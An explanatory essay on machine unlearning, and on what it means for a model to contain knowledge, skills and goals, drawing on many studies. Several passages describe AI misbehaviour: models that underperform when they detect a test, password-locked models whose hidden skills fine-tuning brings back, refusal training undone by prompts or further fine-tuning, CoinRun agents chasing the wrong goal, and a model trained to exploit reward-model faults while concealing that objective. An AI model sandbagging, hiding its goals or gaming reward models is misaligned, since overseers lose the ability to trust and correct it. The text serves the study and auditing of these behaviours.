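Training on unrelated material can sometimes restore what was erased. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that such training consistently moved the weights along the same line as the erasure had, which suggests that it partly reversed the erasure. The reason is less clear in large language models, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the underlying mechanism as poorly understood.

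### Two models with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that weights can hold an ability that outputs don't reveal in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages until the two almost perfectly agreed. Comparing their outputs on such text would have given a tester no reason to think either had learned Korean.

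When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. All three behaved alike before the Korean training, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights.

The third model also suggests a method. A developer can suppress an ability in the usual way and then train a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The copy takes over what the suppressed model displays and leaves behind what it hides. Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed weights:

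θ(start) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old weights to give up. Raising α makes the ability harder to restore, but the model then takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining did. The method did less well on Gemma 2 2B, a model Lee and colleagues hadn't trained, where it lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88% on average. They attribute this to repairing the model with only a tiny fraction of the text used in its original training.

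### Keeping it out from the start

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can leave the subject out of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left out biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a list, about 8% of the total. A more careful filter used a small classifier to check the flagged documents, and it took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

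The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. On the dangerous subject, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Training them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens didn't raise their scores to the unfiltered model's level, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed within a few hundred steps of further training. However, the filtered models could answer the questions when given a relevant passage in the prompt, so filtering had kept the facts out of the weights without removing the ability to read about them.

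Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and compared filtering single words and phrases from the training data with filtering whole documents. When they filtered words and phrases, a model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, at predicting medical text using one 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, it needed about one 30th, presumably because many documents on other subjects contain some medicine. Asked about bone cysts, a filtered model described them as a type of bacteria. Yet linear probes could tell medical text from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, since recognising medical text takes much less than knowing medicine.

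Data filters make mistakes, and a model can learn from the documents they miss. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only those weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. What the model learned from unlabelled biology tended to end up in the reserved part too, so the method removed more than filtering did. The method made training on everything else about 6% less efficient. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, so that a developer could give a trusted laboratory a version with virology and everyone else a version without it. When only some of the data was labelled, this removed the unwanted abilities far better than filtering did.

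Reserving part of a network for a subject comes close to giving that subject its own place in the weights, which facts learned by ordinary training don't seem to have. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training starts.

### The cost of restoring against the cost of teaching

These experiments fit a graded notion of containment better than a yes-or-no one. Something is in the weights to the degree that restoring it costs less than teaching it to a model that never had it. As a ratio,

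r = (cost of restoring it in this model) / (cost of teaching it to a control model)

Suppose a developer says it has removed Welsh from a language model. A tester finds that training on 3 million tokens of Welsh restores the model's earlier performance, while a model never trained on Welsh needs 60 million tokens to reach the same level. The ratio is 0.05, so the treated model needs 95% less data to learn Welsh, and the developer has mostly suppressed the language rather than removed it. If the treated model had needed 57 million tokens, the ratio would have been 0.95, and very little Welsh would have been left.

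One objection is that capable models learn everything quickly. A large model that was trained on a lot of Breton and has learned how grammars work might pick up Welsh from a few million tokens, even if its original training data contained no Welsh. If the control was a smaller or less well-trained model, a ratio of 0.05 could reflect general ability and have little to do with Welsh. Deeb and Roger similarly criticized earlier studies for counting the steps needed for relearning without a reliable baseline.

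The control therefore has to match the treated model in everything except Welsh, with the same design, size and training data minus the Welsh. Ideally it should also go through the unlearning procedure, since that may damage a model's ability to learn. If such a control needs 4 million tokens to learn Welsh and the treated model still relearns it from 3 million, the ratio is 0.75. Welsh left in the weights has then saved only a quarter of the tokens the control needs.

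Published results show how much the control matters. Two of the filtering studies also treated an unfiltered model with RMU and measured how much text on the removed subject each model needed to match the original one. Dividing the cost for RMU by the cost for a filtered model gives these ratios:

| Study | Subject removed | Control model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Trained without biology articles | 0.15 |
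| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment | 0.14 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Trained without medical documents | 0.67 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Trained without medical words and phrases | 0.08 |

In Shilov and colleagues' case, the RMU model needed 13 million tokens, against 85 million and 92 million for the two controls. By three of the four ratios, RMU left most of the subject in the weights. The fourth ratio, 0.67, looks more favorable to RMU, but that control had learned some medicine from other documents, so it needed fewer tokens, which raised the ratio. A tester whose control has already learned part of the subject could therefore wrongly conclude that unlearning had worked.

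Familiarity is a further complication for single facts. A model may learn someone's employer quickly because it has seen the person's name before, even if it never knew the employer. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) controlled for this with invented facts and a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the right answer, another saw the name and the answer but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on a stream of new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones.

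When Zhou taught the copies the right answers, those that had once known them learned faster than those that had only seen the names and answers. Copies that had learned wrong answers had no such advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain it. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning an unseen one. The copies that had once known the right answers still slightly favoured them before this training, but their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

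A good control can also support a claim that removal succeeded. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared models produced by several unlearning methods with a control trained only on the data to be kept. After a little training on some of the removed answers, the best of these models produced hardly more of the removed answers than the control did.

### Where the ratio goes wrong

How quickly a model relearns something depends on more than what the model contains. For example, a model with two weights that computes y = a · b · x gives the same output for every input whether a = 1 and b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. But the first training step changes y by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second version learns some 50 times faster at first.

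Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, applied this kind of argument to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model typically needed 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the material it was trained on, and the filtered model needed 150. They then rewrote the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs, and it needed 225. By this measure, it now appeared to contain less information about the material than the filtered model, although the rewriting had removed none. A similar rewriting of the filtered model eliminated its disadvantage.

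Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once one allows for this. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, since their runs lasted 293 updates and O'Brien and colleagues' lasted up to 10,000. But they are right that the speed of relearning in one training run doesn't measure what the weights contain. A fairer ratio would compare the least effort known to restore the ability in the treated model with the least known for the control. This ratio would be provisional, because someone may find a method that takes less.

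Slow relearning can also result from obstruction. *DETER* (2026) tested a method for suppressing medical knowledge throughout the original training. The largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an ordinary model, about 21 times the 0.10 million needed by a model trained on filtered data. Even if the method had kept out all medical knowledge, the model should have needed no more text than the filtered one, so something must be obstructing learning. The paper acknowledges that a larger model might keep medical knowledge despite the suppression.

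Information can also survive without making relearning any faster. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with one weight, which starts at zero and trains on a single secret label, either +1 or −1, followed by many examples labelled 0. If each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to its target, the secret label sets it to +0.1 or −0.1, and every later example shrinks it by a tenth. After 50 of these, the weight is about 0.0005 from zero. Relearning the label then takes almost as long as learning it from scratch, so the ratio is close to 1, but the weight's sign still reveals the label. The model therefore still contains the label by Deeb and Roger's definition, even though it hardly does when judged by relearning time.

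In a network with billions of weights, nobody would normally know which sign to look at, so the amount of training needed to relearn the information is usually the more practical guide. For a card number or a diagnosis, though, a developer should worry about information that someone might one day learn to read.

### What the law expects of unlearning

People have proposed unlearning as a way to meet the right to erasure and as a remedy in copyright and safety. Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argue that it can't deliver what these proposals expect, because suppressing an output leaves the data behind it in place, and a model can still produce the output after that data is removed.

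Their copyright example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Like a filter for Mia Müller's name, an output filter for Spiderman has to hold information about what it blocks, and it will also block parodies that American law may permit. Courts struggle to decide when two works are too similar, and no program can decide that for them.

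A company that receives a deletion request under privacy law first has to find the data. If a woman asks for her photographs to be removed from a training set, it isn't obvious whether the request covers family pictures or a street scene with her in the background. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, or up to 90 with an extension, which leaves little time to retrain a large model. Even a model retrained without any of her data could still infer her health from details that a user supplies.

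Even perfect retraining can harm the privacy of people who didn't request deletion. If a model stores a company's highest salary and the best-paid employee's data is deleted, the retrained model reveals the second-highest salary. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for some tasks, a person who controls only a few entries can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions, if each response matches what perfect retraining would produce.

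A developer trying to make a model safe can control what it contains but not what people do with its harmless-looking answers. People can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with their filtered models.

Whether unlearning is enough depends on what the law is meant to do. If a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data is the right remedy, and it may not matter that the model can still infer similar things. If the harm comes from what people see, suppressing the output may be enough. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice let Google comply with the right to be forgotten by hiding search results in Europe, without deleting the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues want judges and regulators to ask for reasonable best efforts and to expect imperfect results.

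The later experiments largely support their doubts about guarantees. Filtering and distillation have made it more practical to build a new model that lacks a whole subject, but they do little for a person who wants one fact removed from a model already in use. The cost ratio could help a regulator check a company's claim to have removed something, if a suitable control model exists. There usually won't be one for a single person's data in a very large model, because training it would require the retraining that the company was trying to avoid.

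## What it means for a model to have a skill

Skills are harder to check for than facts. Someone checking whether a model still holds a date of birth has one date to look for, but a single sentence of Welsh, correct or not, doesn't prove whether a model knows the language. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old idea about people. A swimmer can cross a lake if she would succeed were she to try, even if she never does. On their account, a model likewise has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

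The word "try" is in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. On their account, a model is trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest testing whether the output changes when someone alters a part of the prompt that matters to the task, and stays the same when someone alters a part that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it answers 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still answers 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34", it is trying to add. A model that answered 47 and 48 in place of 57 and 58 would also be trying to add, but failing.

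The full definition requires only that the model reliably succeed whenever it tries under at least one set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt wording and sampling method.

### A refusal, a bad prompt and a lucky answer

If a model replies "I can't help with that" to a request for a phishing email, the reply isn't an attempt to write one, so Harding and Sharadin would have the tester discard it instead of counting it as a failure. They also warn against discarding too many replies, since a tester who discards 98 out of 100 has only two left to judge by.

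A badly worded prompt can make a model fail at something it can do. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a speaker produces on a given occasion. An expert on Chinese vases will make mistakes in a dark room, but she still has her expertise. Similarly, adding a few worked examples to a prompt often raises a model's score without changing any weights, so the lower score understated the model's competence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other reasons a model might fail once at a task it can do, including chance and a marking program that misreads the answer.

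The opposite mistake is to credit a model with a skill because it got the right answer. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model's answer will be correct, but it won't change when 23 becomes 24, because the model is following the instruction instead of adding. Changing the question in this way also exposes prompts that contain the answer and shortcuts that work on most of a test. Harding and Sharadin cite research on the language model BERT, which scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another but relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog".

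The definition is problematic for a model that never tries. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a phishing email from the model. The model might still succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think most people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest also requiring that the model have a reasonable probability of doing something that would accomplish the task. That requirement seems right for someone who can only send prompts, but it is less satisfactory for someone who has the weights, because a model can show no sign of Korean in its output and still relearn the language unusually fast.

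### Packed glass and a wire that goes dead

The simplest account of fragility is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes counterexamples that apply to models too. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break when struck, yet it still seems fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask, because it blocks the display of a disposition without removing it. Another counterexample is a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes it go dead whenever something is about to touch it. The wire's disposition to conduct electricity when touched is called finkish, because the device would remove it before it could show.

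A content filter that stops every phishing email masks the model's ability to write them, much as packing masks a glass's fragility. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability, while the product made up of model and filter lacks it. Refusal training is less clear-cut because it changes the weights themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether an object can mask its own dispositions. "Masked" is still a better description than "removed", because refusal training changes the weights little compared with earlier training, the right prompt can get round it, and a little further fine-tuning undoes it. It seems to make the model try less often without affecting how well it does when it tries.

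A model that underperforms when it detects a test still has the skill, but signs of a test in the prompt mask it. The skill looks finkish because it seems to vanish when tested, but the model's weights don't change during the test, whereas the wire loses the property that lets it conduct. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis repaired the simple account by asking what would happen if the object kept the internal property that underlies its disposition. The wire would then conduct, so it counts as live. Schlosser points out in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that this repair deals with finks but not with masks. It therefore doesn't help with the underperforming model, which fails even though it keeps all its weights.

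Such a model can also make the behavioural test for trying give the wrong result. Suppose that during tests it works out each sum and then adds one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the user words the question, so it appears to be trying to add and failing. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not show which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

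Some philosophers say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not simply when struck. Stating the conditions is also useful when describing a model's skills. A developer learns more from "It can write working malware when nothing in the prompt suggests a test" than from being told only that the model has or lacks the skill.

### Skills behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models with hidden skills. For programming, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to give a strong programmer's answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model with 1 billion weights when it didn't. They did the same for mathematics, explaining errors in code and multiple-choice questions, then tried to bring the skills back without using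 the password. Trying to get a model to display an ability it has is called elicitation.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on one skill could restore another that had a different password.

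The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. Adding more demonstrations from Llama 7B didn't help. This would be a serious limitation if a model's hidden skill exceeded that of anyone available to demonstrate it.

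In that situation a tester may still recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the programming skill but worked poorly for mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a much weaker model and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. The researchers usually added them by fine-tuning, shortly after training the models to do well at the hidden tasks. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not much. The researchers didn't test "self-destructing" models, which are designed to thwart fine-tuning. If fine-tuning destroyed the skill it was meant to reveal, the skill would be finkish in the strict sense.

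### Displaying a skill and acquiring one

Fine-tuning on one page of French might reveal that a model already knows French, while fine-tuning on a million pages would teach it the language, with no obvious dividing line between the two. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new model. They count its success as indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took little computation. As with relearning after unlearning, the best comparison is with a similar model that never had the skill.

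Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to draw, because it provides no demonstrations. In the version that developers use for mathematics and programming, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful solutions more probable. Models trained this way do much better at such problems, but they learned only from solutions they had written themselves. It is therefore unclear whether the training gave them new abilities or made them use existing ones more often.

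Researchers usually approach this question with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula is the same as for extracting a memorised passage in several attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt. In 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. Researchers average this over many problems, and the average can rise for one attempt while falling for 256. Suppose that a model starts with a 2% chance on each of two problems, and training makes it good at A but useless at B:

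| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when each model had one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions the original models could already find, and often reduced the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, training a model on solutions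 written by a stronger one raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

A more recent experiment gave a similar result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

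In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed the model it was trained from at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions are soundly reasoned, and that these give the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The average success rate is then 41%. Soundly reasoned solutions do better than this average, so training makes them more common.

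Luck probably doesn't fully explain Yue and colleagues' result. They read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

### Running out of room

The limit on how much a model may write also affects these comparisons. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. When the limit was about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, about 82% of the change in scores came from how often the model finished its answer within the limit. On problems where training had seemed to help at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 0.68 and the originals 0.44, but the originals scored 0.80 when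 given 64,000 tokens.

Yang then looked for problems that a trained model could solve but its original had answered wrongly in eight finished attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any test. Even that may overstate what was new, because a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 85% chance of failing all eight. However, the original models had already learned to reason at length, in most cases from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

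*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training but got right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to set out its answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

### When small improvements add up to a new ability

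Evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve comes mainly from problems harder than those it has already learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic puzzles that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts, on puzzles of that length. But when they applied it to puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on those and on puzzles with 15 to 20.

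A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the puzzle about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the puzzle 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but anyone who looks only at whole puzzles will see a new ability. Both sides in the dispute could accept this description.

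The model does seem to need some earlier exposure to build on. Another of these experiments also used a second setting, with the same arithmetic in a different story. Reinforcement learning carried the models' skill over to that setting if simple examples from it made up at least 1% of the original training data, but not if they made up 0.1% or less.

Results on combining skills are mixed. Models in *OMEGA* (2025) learned pairs of mathematical skills by reinforcement learning but mostly failed at problems that required both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five calculations, but only if their earlier training had included chains of two. *Select and Improve* notes that this result is in tension with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How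 Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that models could solve number puzzles whose solutions had a structure absent from their training.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "ability". A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any solution. So could a program that picks tokens at random, which Harding and Sharadin use as an example of something with almost no abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead counts a model as capable of a task only if its probability of success is above a chosen threshold. Training that raises this probability from 2% to 80% adds an ability if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 1%, because the model already had the ability. As with memorised text, the weights determine the probability but not the threshold, which somebody has to choose.

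Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, but can also combine or extend them to produce new ones. Most of this research used models with at most 32 billion weights, so it may understate what much larger training runs achieve.

### The weights and the whole system

A model's success can also depend on things outside its weights. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and design, and treat the sampling method, prompts and filters as conditions of the test. They regard this division as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model.

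Long reasoning fits their convention well. The text a model writes while working on a problem comes from its weights, so a higher token limit gives it more room to work but no information about the answer. Someone who can do long division on paper still has that skill when she has no paper. By the same logic, Yang's original models had the skill in their weights even when a limit of 4,000 tokens prevented them from showing it.

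Tools are different because they supply information. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to models that can search for documents. Its version also limits the number of searches in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model may have to search for the film and then for the director. If it doesn't already know who directed the film, repeating the first search won't help, however many attempts it gets.

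Zhai and colleagues gave a 7-billion-weight model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five searches per attempt. It answered 77 at least once, and 81 after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the training expanded what the model could do, but the evidence for this is weak. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence that the kind of training matters is stronger. A version trained to imitate expert searches answered 73 questions. It missed nine that the version trained by reinforcement learning answered, and answered one that the other version missed.

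As with Gemini's answers, the fact may come from a document, while the weights contribute the skill of choosing searches and combining the results. A tester can separate the two by asking the same question with the search tool switched off. The distinction matters most for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't know what tools other people will connect to it.

Making many attempts is useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. At a 2% success rate, 256 attempts produce about five right answers and 251 wrong ones. A programmer can find the right ones by running tests, but a patient given 256 possible diagnoses can't tell which are right. As in the Suno case, whoever picks out a right answer also supplies information, here about 5.6 bits. If a program chose tokens at random, finding a particular 300-token solution would take about 4,500 bits, at 15 bits per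 token, and all the skill would be in the checking. When a model succeeds 2% of the time, nearly all the skill is in its weights.

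## What it means for a model to have a goal

A skill is something a model can do if it tries, while a goal concerns what it tries to do. Suppose someone says that a hotel-booking chatbot has the goal of selling rooms in one chain. That could mean four different things, and each calls for different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The goal predicts what the chatbot recommends | Its recommendations, compared with what rival goals would predict |
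| The network represents the goal internally | Probes and other readings of its activations |
| That representation steers its choices | Changes to the representation that alter the recommendations |
| The goal stays the same across contexts | Repeated tests with other users, languages and tasks |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the chatbot's list of hotels happens to include only that chain, the goal predicts every recommendation, though nothing in the network has to represent it. A model that summarises *Macbeth* probably represents the wish to be king but doesn't have that wish itself. A chatbot might also promote the chain in English but never in German.

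The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we have sufficient reason to speak of a system's goals if treating it as having beliefs and desires helps us predict its behaviour. He called this treatment the intentional stance. It helps with a chess program, because an opponent will predict the program's moves better by asking which move would win than by tracing the code.

### The coin and the end of the level

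The same behaviour can fit two different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In training, it was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

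In every training level, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same moves and earned the same points, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers intended. Only a level with the coin somewhere else can distinguish the two goals. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere.

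How often the agent got the coin would have been a poor test of its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Reach the end" is ambiguous, since it could mean reaching the wall at the end or continuing to move right. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how many points are still to come, which guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. To test whether the agents were heading for the wall, the researchers made it permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached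 the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have found a clear internal representation of value but made the wrong prediction, because the critic doesn't choose the moves.

### Learned objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a more demanding version of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish the objective that training rewards from the objective, if any, that the trained model itself optimises. People often illustrate the distinction with evolution, which selected humans for the number of their descendants, while humans themselves care about things like food and love.

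A model has a learned objective in this sense only if training has taught it to search, which means comparing possible actions and picking the one that scores best by some internal standard. A traditional chess program works this way, with one piece of code that scores positions and another that looks for moves leading to high scores. Because the program's goal is stored separately from its skill at finding moves, a programmer can reverse the sign of the score and the program will look for losing moves as effectively as it looked for winning ones.

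The CoinRun agents may have no internal score that they maximise. A set of reflexes, such as running right and jumping at obstacles, would produce the same play. Langosco and colleagues stress that their experiments don't show that the agents learned to search, and that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching. One can safely predict these agents' moves by supposing that they aim to go right, but the experiments don't establish that the weights contain that aim as something separate.

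### How much a goal helps with prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random. For a single choice among n actions, the measure is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)]

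where P(action) is proportional to exp(β · U), and U is how much the action serves the goal. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The number β says how reliably the system picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random, and at infinity it always picks the best. Trying every β allows for systems that pursue a goal clumsily.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and that U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = log 2, which makes the odds of moving towards the cheese 2 to ½, a probability of 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always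 runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure records only how far the cheese explains the behaviour.

Easy goals produce low scores. In a small grid game, a perfect player's score fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more ways of playing would have reached the target anyway.

On CoinRun's training levels, the measure would give "get the coin" and "reach the end" identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on the situations tested and on which outcomes a researcher thinks to measure. If the outcome is a language model's own text, any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can get the maximum score, because its behavior perfectly fits the goal of writing that answer.

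Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that probes don't avoid the difficulty, because researchers have to train them on examples of goal-directed systems and so must decide beforehand which systems are goal-directed.

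They are right that "it wants the cheese" is too vague to be true or false as it stands. But experiments can answer many of their questions. A researcher can swap the cheese or feed the mouse first, just as Langosco and colleagues could make the wall permeable. Researchers still have to choose which of the endless possible differences are worth testing, and for a safety tester that depends on which could hurt somebody.

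### A model with a planted objective

Nobody intended the CoinRun agents to run past the coin. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model an undesirable goal to see whether other people could find it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The planted goal was to exploit the faults of reward models. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents about 52 supposed faults, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even when chocolate is unsuitable. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the faults and left out the other five.

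The model exploited those five faults as well. An objective such as "do whatever reward models score highly" would explain this, but a collection of 47 separate habits would not. The model learned about the five faults from the invented documents, so what it had learned about reward models must have steered its behavior.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, looking for features in the activations that pointed to the objective, and trying prompts that might reveal it. The team that failed had access to neither the weights nor the training data. One useful method is to have the network write the user's side of a conversation. The researchers had trained it not to disclose the objective when writing as the assistant, but it could still reveal the objective when writing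 as the user.

This is about as good as current evidence for a goal gets, partly because the researchers knew what the goal was. A goal that arose by accident might not match any description an auditor would think of.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

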